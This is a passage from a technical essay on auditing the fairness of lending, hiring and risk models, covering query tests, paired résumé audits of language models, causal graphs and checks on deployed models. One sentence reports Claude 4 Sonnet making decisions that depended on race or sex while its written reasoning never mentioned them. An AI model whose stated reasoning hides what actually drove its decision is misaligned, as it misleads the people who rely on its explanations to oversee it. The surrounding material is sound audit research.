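Even if every tested pair passes, the auditor needs a further assumption to confirm individual fairness. Suppose a score depends only on income, and d allows it to change by at most 0.01 per $1,000. The auditor tests every multiple of $1,000 from $0 to $200,000 and finds no violation. The score could still jump at $50,500 and return to normal before $51,000. If the auditor also knows that the score never changes by more than 0.05 per $1,000, such a jump is impossible. Every income in the range is within $500 of a tested one, so its score is within 0.025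 of a score the auditor has seen, and all pairs meet the condition to within 0.06. This takes 201 queries for one input, but about 10²³ for ten inputs if each is tested at 201 values in every combination.

A weaker conclusion takes far fewer queries. *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids* (2012) gives a test that needs about n·log k/ε queries for n inputs with k levels each. It never rejects a score that satisfies the condition, and it usually rejects one that would have to change on more than a fraction ε of all possible profiles to satisfy it. With ten inputs, 1,000 levels and ε of 1%, that is about 10,000 queries, ignoring constants. But this fraction counts every possible profile equally, including absurd ones. *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* (2023) proves that when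 the tester knows a real population only through samples, the number of queries can grow very quickly with the range of the score.

### Guarantees about how often violations occur

Another approach is to estimate how common violations are. Rothblum and Yona call a score h approximately fair if, for two people x and x′ drawn at random from the population,

Pr[ |h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ ] ≤ α

Here γ is a small extra allowance and α is the largest acceptable share of violations. They show that perfect fairness on a sample does not generally carry over to the population, but this approximate version does if the sample is large enough. If an auditor tests one fixed model on 3,000 random pairs, with no person in more than one pair, and finds no violations, the auditor can be 95% confident that violations make up less than 0.1% of all pairs.

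That figure can mislead because most random pairs are not similar. If only one pair in 2,000 is close enough for d to restrict the scores, a model could treat every such pair unfairly and still have a violation rate of 0.05%. Rothblum and Yona also acknowledge that the guarantee does not protect single individuals or small groups.

A better method is to draw a person at random and then construct a similar profile. Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, estimate how often such a pair receives different decisions. Suppose every input is a yes or no, and each answer independently has a 10% chance of changing in the similar profile. A model that depends on a single answer treats 10% of pairs differently, while one that approves people when exactly one of two answers is yes treats 18% differently, because changing either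 answer alone reverses the decision. Any yes-or-no model on such inputs is a weighted sum of patterns like these, called its Fourier expansion, and the weights determine the share of pairs treated differently.

The method uses adaptive queries to find the largest weights and calculates the share from them, without knowing what kind of model it is testing. Its estimate is within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number of queries grows roughly as

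(1/ε) · √log(1/δ)

For a precision of one percentage point, 1/ε is 100, compared with 1/ε² = 10,000 for random sampling, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The guarantee covers the average over the chosen population and method of creating similar profiles, so the auditor has to justify both choices.

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide a similar guarantee for language models in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*. They calculate high-confidence bounds on the probability of an unbiased response when prompts come from a stated distribution. For example, if 20 of 1,000 randomly drawn sets of prompts produced biased responses, a standard 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 1.2% to 3.1%.

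### Paired audits of language models

The largest recent paired audit of hiring, by Gao and colleagues, covers 14 language models released between 2023 and 2026. The researchers took about 6,000 real American job postings and wrote four pairs of résumés for each. The two résumés in a pair were identical except for the name. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered yes or no on whether to offer the candidate a phone screen. The table shows five of the models.

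| Model | Release | Share accepted | Average gap | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 2.1 points for White names | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | 0.6 points for Black names | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | 3.0 points for Black names | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | none detected | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 1.6 points for Black names | 5.9% |

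GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White names and the only one that favoured men, the latter by 1.9 points. Of the 13 newer models, four showed no clear racial gap and nine favoured Black names, although two of those nine results disappear after a correction for testing many models. Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap exceeds the 1.6 points that a more recent field experiment found at 108 large American companies. But the model accepted 91% of résumés and human employers accept very few, so its preference was far weaker than theirs in relative terms.

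Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. They combined 12 profiles in each field with 40 pairs of names and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting between Black and White names was 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. In lending, the models rated Black names 0.045 points higher on a five-point scale, which was also not significant after correction. The ranking results were less precise. When the researchers added artificial disparities to the triage rankings, they could reliably detect the large ones but not the smallest.

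Other audits have found larger gaps, in both directions. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) summarises a study of more than 360,000 randomised résumés in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. A comparison by race alone could miss much of this difference. The paper also describes an audit of résumé search systems that favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons, though that figure doesn't measure how large the gaps were.

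Vohra and Ravikiran point out that such studies differ in models, materials, name signals and measures all at once, so comparing their results cannot show why they disagree. Studies that change one thing at a time are more informative. Gao and colleagues changed only the model and kept the test the same, and the direction of the result reversed.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, kept the models the same and changed the context. With short prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, four open-weight models showed racial gaps of less than about two percentage points. The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates, and three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.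 Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black and female candidates. The gaps remained about as large after the researchers deleted Meta's statements about diversity, so those statements do not seem to explain them.

These results fit the small gaps that Vohra and Ravikiran found, because their prompts were also minimal. An auditor who tests a model without an employer's instructions could therefore miss a bias that appears once those instructions are added.

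Paired queries also revealed 63 cases in which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the demographic signal but its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

### Noise, names and other signals

A flipped pair from a language model does not by itself show that race or sex caused the change. Replacing a name also changes the text, and language models can react to trivial changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (*Compared to What?*, 2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model changed 14.9% of its answers. When they reworded a sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The auditor therefore needs a baseline, such as the flip rate for paraphrases that alter about as many words as the swap. For hiring, another baseline is the flip rate for pairs of résumés with two different White-sounding names. Gao and colleagues' pairs always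 compare a White-sounding name with a Black-sounding one, so their 7.4% flip rate for GPT-5.4-mini may have little to do with race.

This problem affects the average gap less, because random flips go in both directions and largely cancel out. When Yang and colleagues applied their baseline to a task of matching biographies to occupations, they still found a clear gender bias in a consistent direction.

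A model can give different answers to the same prompt. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study of six models whose answers differed in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated runs. They recommend measuring this noise and using several names per group, because with only one name per group, an auditor can't separate the effect of race from the effect of the particular name. In their own tests of 24 model configurations, none of 1,386 comparisons between patient groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The share of responses that gave the same reference patient a high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations.

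Names also signal class. Suppose a model approves 60% of applicants with White names common in wealthy families and 50% of those with White names common in poor families, and the rates for Black names are 5 percentage points lower in each class. An auditor who compares wealthy White names with poor Black names will find a 15-point gap, but comparing names of the same class reduces it to 5 points. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a name rarely indicates only one attribute. People may not read the signal as researchers intend, according to *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), and names cannot convey age consistently.

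A model may also fail to infer race from a name. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked GPT-5.2 to infer users' race. It identified users with Black-associated names as Black in 9% to 36% of cases, depending on the list of names, compared with 99% when the prompt stated their race. A test that finds no gap between names may therefore reveal little about how the model treats people whose race is given in the prompt.

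Tonneau and colleagues compared four signals of race (names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels) across 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals gave clearly opposite results about which race the model favoured. The result of an audit based on a single signal would have differed from the majority direction about a third of the time. Auditors should report each signal's result separately, since an average could hide the disagreement.

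### Profiles that no applicant would submit

Artificial profiles can be unrealistic. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tests mortgage decisions with 1,500 paired prompts, choosing incomes between $40,000 and $150,000 and loans between $200,000 and $1 million at random. Unless the two are linked, some applicants will earn about $40,000 and ask to borrow almost $1 million. How a model treats them may have little bearing on how it treats ordinary borrowers. Individual fairness has the same problem in principle. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) notes that the definition applies to every possible input, so a model could violate it because of two profiles that nobody would ever submit.

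In *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, Hansen and Loftus (2023) doubt that any audit based only on inputs and outputs is valid when the stakes are high and interests conflict. They focus on partial dependence plots. To draw one, an auditor sets a chosen input to the same value in every profile, records the average output, and repeats this for other values. For an input with two values, such as sex, the difference between the two averages equals the average gap from paired queries, so their objections apply to both methods.

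Averaging results across pairs can hide interactions between attributes. A hiring model could favour older men and younger women equally strongly and show an average gender gap of zero, just as equal overall selection rates can hide gaps between subgroups. Looking at individual pairs, or at each age group separately, would reveal the problem.

Their other objections are harder to answer. In their simulation of 2,000 job seekers, only 23% of one gender group apply for the job, compared with 63% of the other, so the applicants do not represent the population. Experience also grows with age at a different rate for each gender, possibly because of earlier unfairness. A model that uses only experience would pass every test that changes only the gender field. Hansen and Loftus conclude that auditors have to consider the causal structure of the real world and where the data came from.

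Cen and Alur defend black-box queries because they let an auditor observe a model under any condition, including ones that have not yet occurred. An auditor of the lender above could test men who took long parental leave, even if past records contained only a few. Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot reveal the developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. But their claim that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the AI would behave in practice is too strong. Karvonen and Marks's results show that the queries must at least include the same instructions and context that the employer uses.

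Hansen and Loftus are right that paired queries cannot show that a lender or employer is fair. Their argument is weaker against the narrower finding that a model responds to sex, because an odd profile can show this as well as a realistic one. To show that the response affects actual applicants, the auditor can start with real applications and change one field, as Karvonen and Marks did with 111 résumés. But more realistic signals of identity make the result harder to interpret. Tonneau and colleagues note that an explicit label isolates race well but is not very realistic, while names, dialect and past conversations are more natural but carry other information that could also change the model's answer.

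## What the auditor cannot settle without a causal graph

The impossibility theorems hold regardless of why base rates differ, so an auditor can apply them without knowing the cause. Without a causal graph, however, the auditor cannot explain why a gap exists or test a criterion defined in terms of causes, such as counterfactual fairness.

Both tasks require a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence others. Paired queries reveal a small part of it, namely whether an input such as sex affects the model's output when the other inputs stay the same. They don't reveal how the inputs affect one another, such as whether an applicant's sex affected their income.

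### Two scenarios with identical data

Hardt and colleagues constructed two scenarios that look very different in terms of fairness but produce exactly the same statistics. In both, half of the people have A = 1 and half have A = −1. The outcome Y is also 1 or −1, instead of the usual 1 or 0, to keep the formulas short.

In the first scenario, an insurer knows each applicant's driving record, D, and their group. The groups have different base rates, and the driving record depends on group only through the outcome:

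P(Y = y | A = a) = 1/(1 + e^(−2ay))

D = Y + noise

The noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. About 88% of one group and 12% of the other have the positive outcome. Because group membership helps to predict the outcome, the most accurate score adds it to the driving record:

S₁ = D + A

An applicant with a driving record of 0.5 has a 95% chance of the positive outcome in one group and a 27% chance in the other. The insurer appears to be profiling people by group. It could do the same without recording applicants' group by using a proxy, such as the language an applicant speaks at home.

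In the second scenario, a lender knows each applicant's wealth, W. Wealth differs between the groups, but people with the same wealth repay equally often whatever their group:

W is normal with variance 1 and mean a + 1, with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2a)), or mean a − 1 otherwise

P(Y = y | W = w) = 1/(1 + e^(−2wy))

The most accurate score is now S₁ = W, which doesn't use group membership at all.

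To show that the data are identical, we start with the scores. In the first scenario, S₁ equals a + Y + noise, so it is centred on a + 1 when Y is 1, which happens with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2a)), and on a − 1 otherwise. Wealth has exactly this distribution in the second scenario.

The odds of a positive outcome also match. In the first scenario, they are e^(2a) for someone from group a before the insurer sees their driving record. A record of d multiplies these odds by e^(2d), giving e^(2(a + d)) = e^(2S₁). In the second scenario, the odds are e^(2W), which also equals e^(2S₁). Group, score and outcome therefore occur together in the same proportions in both scenarios.

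Hardt and colleagues also find the most accurate score that has equal error rates at every cut-off. In both scenarios it is S₂ = S₁ − A.

| | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score, S₁ | driving record plus group | wealth |
| Most accurate score with equal error rates, S₂ | driving record | wealth minus group |

In the first scenario, error-rate balance removes the profiling, but in the second it introduces an adjustment for group, which Hardt and colleagues call a form of "corrective discrimination". Even with unlimited records, an auditor could not tell which was happening. In both scenarios, at a cut-off of 0, S₁ has true positive rates of 98% and 50% and false positive rates of 50% and 2%, while S₂ has a true positive rate of 84% and a false positive rate of 16% for everyone. S₁ is also calibrated in Chouldechova's weaker sense in both scenarios, and S₂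 is not calibrated in either.

Hardt and colleagues conclude that their criterion cannot prove a system fair or unfair. They recommend using it to find problems that deserve further investigation.

### What extra columns and queries add

Records of the inputs would not settle the matter by themselves. Suppose a dataset has three columns, where the first is group membership and the third always equals the sum of the first two. The second could be a driving record, and the third calculated by adding group membership to it. Or the third could be wealth, and the second calculated by subtracting group membership from it. The numbers are the same either way, so the auditor has to know what the columns mean and where they came from.

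An auditor can sometimes learn more from queries than from records, because queries can include combinations of inputs that the provider's formula treats differently. If the insurer's form asks for driving record and group, and the lender's form asks for wealth and group, the auditor can tell the two formulas apart by switching only the group. The switch changes S₁ by two points for the insurer and changes nothing for the lender.

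But suppose each company buys a single number from a data broker and feeds only that number into its model. The insurer's number already includes the adjustment for group, while the lender's is simply wealth. The two models return the same answer to every query. Even an auditor who knew the whole formula could not learn from it why one group is wealthier than the other.

### Counterfactual fairness

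Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a criterion that depends on exactly this kind of information. It requires a causal model, which consists of a graph and an equation for each variable. Each equation calculates the variable from its direct causes and from background factors, U, that nobody has measured. A model is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

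The left side is the chance of decision y for a person from group a with inputs x. The right side is the chance of the same decision for that person if their group had been a′, with everything that group membership causes changed accordingly. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) notes that the formula can also be read as comparing two hypothetical people with the same background factors but from different groups.

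An example from Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, shows how the calculation works. Prompted by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, they imagine a tax authority that predicts fraud from income, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nationality, N, is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and being an immigrant lowers income by 0.2:

I = 0.5 + 0.2N + U

Bob is a local with an income of 0.9. We first compute his background factor, U = 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2. We then set his nationality to 0 and recalculate his income, which comes to 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7.

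Suppose the authority's model flags everyone with an income below 0.8. It does not flag Bob, but it would flag him if he were an immigrant, so it violates counterfactual fairness.

The verdict changes if nationality has no effect on income. Locals could still earn more on average, for example because the country grants nationality more readily to people with high incomes. Switching Bob's nationality would then leave his income at 0.9, and the same model would pass. An auditor could find the exact cut-off by querying the model and still not know which verdict is right, because that depends on whether nationality affects income in the labour market, which queries can't reveal.

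A model can also pass an attribute flip but fail counterfactual fairness, or the reverse. Kusner and colleagues describe an insurer in a world where aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer ignores race and charges more for red cars, switching the race field doesn't change the price, yet the insurer overcharges people of that race for a preference unrelated to accidents. If it uses both race and colour, it can subtract the part of the preference that comes from race. This model is counterfactually fair, at least when the relationships are linear, but fails the attribute flip.

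### What the graph alone leaves open

An auditor can sometimes confirm counterfactual fairness without any equations. Kusner and colleagues prove that a model passes if it uses only inputs that the protected attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly. The auditor needs to know only which inputs those are, but there may be none. In data on 21,790 American law students, Kusner and colleagues judged that race and sex influenced both available academic inputs, college grades and admission test scores.

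"Counterfactual Fairness" had to estimate what students' results would have been without the influence of race and sex. One model used an estimate of each student's underlying knowledge, and another used only the part of each result that race and sex did not predict. The typical error in predicting first-year grades rose from 0.873 for a model that used all the data, including race and sex, to 0.929 and 0.918 for these two models. Leaving out only race and sex gave an error of 0.894, but that model was not counterfactually fair.

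When a model uses inputs affected by the protected attribute, the auditor needs the causal equations as well as a correct graph. Suppose a model approves people with high incomes, and an experiment, impossible in practice, assigns nationality at random and finds that half of each group has a high income. Nationality might affect nobody's income, which would make the model counterfactually fair. Or it might raise income for half the population and lower it for the other half, so that switching nationality would reverse every decision. The experiment would give the same result in both cases. Kusner and colleagues accept that such equations are generally impossible to test fully, even with experimental data on every variable, and describe them as conjectures that analysts should revise when new data contradict them.

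Kusner and colleagues also suggest that their criterion makes the conflict between equal opportunity and predictive parity irrelevant. If group membership affects whether people repay, they argue, a lender should predict a version of repayment with the effect of group removed, rather than repayment itself. This version has the same base rate in both groups. That is a reason to choose a different target, but under the theorems, the lender's decisions will still violate at least one of the two criteria when measured against actual repayment, outside the usual exceptions.

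### Criteria for particular paths

Counterfactual fairness forbids every effect of the protected attribute on the decision, which can seem too strict. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. The gap disappeared within departments, because women had more often applied to departments that were harder to get into. Sex could have affected admission directly, through biased decisions, or indirectly, through the choice of department. A path-specific criterion forbids some of these paths and allows others.

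*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) calls a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute affects it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if some path of arrows leads from the protected attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. In the Berkeley case, the path from gender through department choice to admission counts as discrimination unless department choice is resolving, which it may not be if, for instance, some departments discouraged women from applying.

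The same judgement decides the case of the earlier lender, which never reads the sex field but refuses everyone who has taken long parental leave. Flipping the sex field shows that sex has no direct path to the decision, the only path-specific result that queries can establish. Whether the lender discriminates through parental leave depends on why more women take it and whether the auditor accepts that reason. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) relates the two paths to American law. The direct path corresponds to disparate treatment, which concerns the use of the protected attribute itself. Indirect paths fall under disparate impact, where an employer or lender can defend some of them as necessary for its business.

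Kilbertus and colleagues prove that statistical tests cannot generally detect unresolved discrimination, even when everyone agrees which variables are resolving. The result applies to the most accurate score overall and to the most accurate score among those with equal error rates. Their proof reuses the two scenarios from Hardt and colleagues.

A possible objection to this proof is that the graphs behind the two scenarios would normally produce different statistical patterns, and the patterns match here only because some influences cancel out exactly. Analysts often assume that such cancellation does not occur, an assumption called faithfulness. Kilbertus and colleagues answer that cancellation is natural when someone designs a score. For example, a lender that subtracts group from wealth until the error rates are equal creates the cancellation deliberately.

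They also define a criterion for proxies, such as names, which are easier to change than race or sex. A score shows no proxy discrimination if setting everyone's proxy to one value gives the same distribution of scores as setting it to another. Suppose a hiring score is

score = 2 × experience − name signal

and that a one-point higher name signal has led past employers to give a person 0.5 points more experience. Raising the name signal by one point then adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 through experience and subtracts 1 directly, so the total effect is zero and the score passes. A score of 2 × experience ignores names but fails, because the name still affects it through past employers. An auditor who changes only the name would reach the opposite verdict on both. Queries can reveal the 2 and the −1 in the formula, but not the 0.5, which is a fact about employers. The auditor can do without this fact only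 if the name does not affect any of the model's other inputs.

### Why data do not identify one graph

With only two variables, data cannot show the direction of an arrow. If locals earn more than immigrants, nationality may affect income or income may affect nationality, and either arrow can reproduce the whole dataset. A third variable helps only sometimes. Suppose that nationality and income are unrelated among people who live in the same district. Three graphs fit this pattern:

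- nationality → district → income
- nationality ← district ← income
- nationality ← district → income

Nationality affects income only in the first graph. Statisticians call a set of causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences a Markov equivalence class. Under standard assumptions, a search algorithm can use the data to identify the class but not to choose a graph within it. Other knowledge can rule out some of the graphs. For example, an adult's income cannot affect where they were born. But the number of possible graphs grows very quickly with the number of variables, and ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸.

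Valério and colleagues propose auditing a model over many plausible causal graphs instead of choosing one. They draw repeated samples from the data, run a search algorithm on each sample, and list every graph in the resulting equivalence classes. For each graph, they fit a set of equations, calculate what each person's inputs would be if they belonged to the other group, and count how many predictions change. The spread of these results shows how much the verdict depends on the choice of graph.

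The first test used simulated data with a protected attribute A and two inputs, X₁ and X₂. The table gives results for a logistic regression that predicted the outcome from both inputs. The switch rate is the share of people with a negative prediction who would get a positive one if A changed from 0 to 1.

| Assumption | Graphs | Average switch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 327 | 20.5% | 0% to 60.0% |
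| X₁ and X₂ cannot affect A | 109 | 57.9% | 50.0% to 66.7% |
| A does not directly affect X₁ | 209 | 0.4% | 0% to 6.7% |
| A does not directly affect X₂ | 100 | 18.4% | 0% to 59.2% |

Without any assumptions, the audit could not determine whether the model was fair. With the same data and model, assuming that A comes first made the model look clearly unfair, while ruling out one arrow made it look almost perfectly fair. A narrow interval therefore means that the graphs the auditor allowed give similar results, but it is not evidence that the auditor allowed the right graphs.

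Valério and colleagues then trained three models on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending, leaving out race. They assumed that race, age and sex did not affect one another and could not result from a person's criminal record or current charge, which left 352 possible causal graphs. Depending on the model, 26.5% to 42.2% of the white defendants predicted not to reoffend would have been predicted to reoffend if they had been Black. The widest 95% interval for these estimates ran only from 24.5% to 29.1%. For income predictions on the Adult data, the audit suggested no discrimination, but with high uncertainty, when they assumed nothing about the causal order of the variables. When they assumed that traits such as sex and age came first, the audit showed with high confidence that the predictions were unfair to women.

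These audits assume that no hidden variable influences two recorded variables, and they use linear equations for the real data. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, warns that hidden common causes can make a model unfair in use even though it passed a causal test. Kilbertus developed methods to calculate how unfair such a model could become if hidden causes of a given strength existed. An auditor could use them to report how wrong the graph would have to be to change the verdict.

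### Bounds for COMPAS

When the data and a causal graph don't determine an effect, they may still limit its size. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) calculates such limits for the COMPAS scores. Its method allows hidden common causes and does not assume linear equations. It samples many causal models that fit the data and the graph, calculates the effect in each, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results.

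Researchers divided each gap in high scores (those above 5) into three parts. The direct effect runs straight from the attribute to the score, and the indirect effect runs through charges or prior convictions. The third part, which they call spurious, comes from common causes, such as a neighbourhood linked to both race and the score.

African-American defendants were 25.4 percentage points more likely than others to have a high COMPAS score. Rho and colleagues put the spurious part of this gap at 23.5 to 27.7 points and the direct and indirect effects of race at exactly zero. By their analysis, COMPAS therefore satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race.

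The two zeros follow from the graph rather than from measurement, because the graph has no path of arrows from race to the score, even through prior convictions. Rho and colleagues obtained this graph by running a search algorithm and then removing arrows they considered implausible. Yet they also note that a biased judge could treat the same conduct more strictly because of a defendant's race, which would give race an effect on prior records.

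Valério and colleagues' result depends on the opposite assumption, that race affects a person's recorded history. Their models did not use race, so changing a defendant's race could alter a prediction only by altering inputs such as prior convictions. The two audits examined different models but used data from the same county, and they differ mainly in this assumption, which queries to COMPAS could not test.

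For sex, the bounds were too wide to be very useful. Men were 6.3 points more likely than women to have a high score. The indirect effect could be anywhere from −2 to 17 points, and the spurious part anywhere from −13 to 15, so the data did not show whether either was positive or negative.

Rho and colleagues argue that a spurious gap can still be unfair when an algorithm produces it. If COMPAS gives higher scores to people from certain neighbourhoods, learning that race did not cause the difference may not help a Black defendant. This is a sensible warning that an algorithm can satisfy counterfactual fairness and still be unfair. It also means that auditors who agree on the causal graph may still disagree about whether the algorithm is fair.

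### Outcomes that the decision changes

A prediction can lead to an action that prevents the predicted outcome. If a hospital treats the patients it considers most at risk, many of them will recover and look low-risk in its records. Unlike the repayments that refused borrowers would have made, these outcomes are recorded, but they are the wrong ones for judging the prediction because they reflect the treatment.

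*Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021) instead uses Y⁰, the outcome that would have occurred without any intervention. Its example is a school district that assigns tutors to students who might fail. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 students and tutoring rescues half of the students who would otherwise fail.

| | Minority group | Majority group |
|---|---|---|
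| Would fail without a tutor | 400 | 200 |
| Of these, received a tutor | 240 | 80 |
| Of these, passed because of the tutor | 120 | 40 |
| Needed a tutor and still failed | 280 | 160 |

Suppose a model flags 80% of the students who failed and 10% of those who passed, in both groups. Its error rates, measured against the recorded outcomes, are equal. But among the minority students who needed a tutor, it flags 80% of the 280 who failed and 10% of the 120 who passed, a total of 236 out of 400, or 59%. In the majority group, it flags 132 out of 200, or 66%. More effective tutoring would lower both shares and widen the gap. If tutors kept 80% of the students who needed and had them from failing, the shares would be about 46% and 58%. A district that then gave tutors only to flagged students would reach a smaller share of the minority students who needed help than the 60% it had reached before.

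Switching to Y⁰ does not avoid the impossibility theorems. Mishler and colleagues note that, as with recorded outcomes, no two of demographic parity, error-rate balance and calibration can hold together for Y⁰ except under unrealistic conditions. The algebra is the same, but the base rate is now the share of students who would fail without a tutor.

However, the size of the conflict can depend on which outcome the auditor uses. Suppose 40% of students in each group would fail without a tutor, and tutors reach 60% of those students in one group but 20% in the other. If tutoring prevents failure half the time, the recorded failure rates are 28% and 36%. The theorems then apply to the recorded outcomes but not to Y⁰, for which the base rates are equal. An auditor who sees only the records could wrongly attribute a gap between the groups to a difference in need.

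The auditor can estimate error rates for Y⁰ without looking inside the model, but needs records of people's characteristics, the decisions about them and what happened next. The auditor must also make three assumptions. One student's tutoring must not affect another's results. Every kind of student must have some chance of going without a tutor. Among students with the same recorded characteristics and prediction, the choice of who gets a tutor must be unrelated to who needs one. If a teacher notices that a student is struggling and arranges help without recording the reason, the last assumption is false, and more queries to the model would not reveal this.

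### Whether race or sex can be a cause

Counterfactuals about tutoring are fairly easy to interpret, because a school could withhold a tutor. It is less clear what it means to change a person's race or sex and let everything else adjust. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that causal graphs misrepresent what these categories are.

They criticize an assumption called modularity, which says that one arrow in a graph can change while the others, and the meaning of every variable, stay the same. They compare sex with being Catholic. An analyst could draw arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing in the resurrection, and try to estimate the effect of being Catholic apart from these. But the beliefs and practices are part of what Catholicism is. If all Catholics gave them up, the word would no longer refer to the same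 religion, so there is no separate "Catholic" variable whose effect the analyst could isolate.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the same is true of sex. A graph of Berkeley admissions has an arrow from sex to choice of department, as if sex were a bodily trait that caused women to avoid mathematics. In their view, the idea that mathematics is for men is part of what sex means as a social category, and this is why unequal treatment by sex is a moral problem. They propose drawing diagrams of what makes up a category, and then debating which ways of acting on it are wrong.

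Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Changing the name on a job application, for example, alters the race that an employer perceives. Kilbertus and colleagues similarly separate race from its proxies and apply their test to the proxies. These replies work well for paired queries, since an auditor can change a name or a field on a form. They are less convincing for the claim that Bob's income would have been 0.2 lower if he had been an immigrant, because that claim is about his whole life rather than how an employer reads his application.

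*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) replies more directly by treating race as a high-level summary of more specific features, much as temperature summarises the motion of molecules. The analyst has to state which features make up race and which are its effects. Race can then be a cause in the ordinary sense, and critics can challenge the stated assumptions on moral or factual grounds. The paper accepts much of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's point about what race is but rejects their conclusion that causal models cannot represent it.

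The choice of features can decide an audit's result. The lender discussed earlier refuses anyone who has taken long parental leave. If caring for children is an effect of sex, the lender affects women indirectly, and an auditor might excuse this as a business necessity. But if caring for children is part of what being a woman means in that society, refusing people who took long leave is much closer to refusing women. The lender would answer every query the same way in either case.

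## Checking the deployed model, and what further access adds

A query audit describes the answers the auditor received, but a lender's customers may get different ones. The lender may update its model after the audit, offer auditors an interface that differs from its product, or treat auditors differently from other users.

Researchers have run into such differences. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Meta and independent scientists of whether Facebook's recommendation algorithm polarises users. The study drew criticism because the algorithm had behaved differently beforehand. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which data from TikTok's interface for researchers did not match what users experienced. Such differences can be accidental.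 An engineer may release a routine update in the middle of an audit, or an interface for developers may lack a filter that the finished product applies.

### Noticing an update

The easiest check is to submit the same queries again. Suppose the auditor resubmits 300 randomly chosen profiles from each group a month after the audit, and every answer is the same. For each group, the auditor can then be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of decisions have changed. If so, each selection rate has moved by less than one percentage point, and the gap between them by less than two. If the model's answers vary at random, as those of language models often do, the auditor also needs to know how many would change without an update.

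If some answers change, the number of changed decisions is a poor guide to the effect on fairness. The lender in the first example approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in group a and 300 of 1,000 in group b. A new model could reverse hundreds of decisions and still approve 600 and 300, leaving the gap in approval rates at 30 points. Another update might change only 50 decisions, all new approvals in group b, and narrow the gap to 25 points.

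*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies which updates preserve a model's gap in selection rates. Yan and Zhang had earlier considered updates that leave the model's answers to the audit queries unchanged. Ajarra and Basu object that this condition rules out almost any real update, because the queries in Yan and Zhang's method are enough to reconstruct the model.

In the paper's own approach, the provider tells the auditor what kind of model it may switch to, such as a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), and shares the current model's decisions on a random sample of people. The easier version of the auditor's task is to find one model of the new kind whose gap is within ε of the current model's gap, and the harder version is to find all such models. The provider could then switch to any model in that set without changing the audited gap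 by more than ε.

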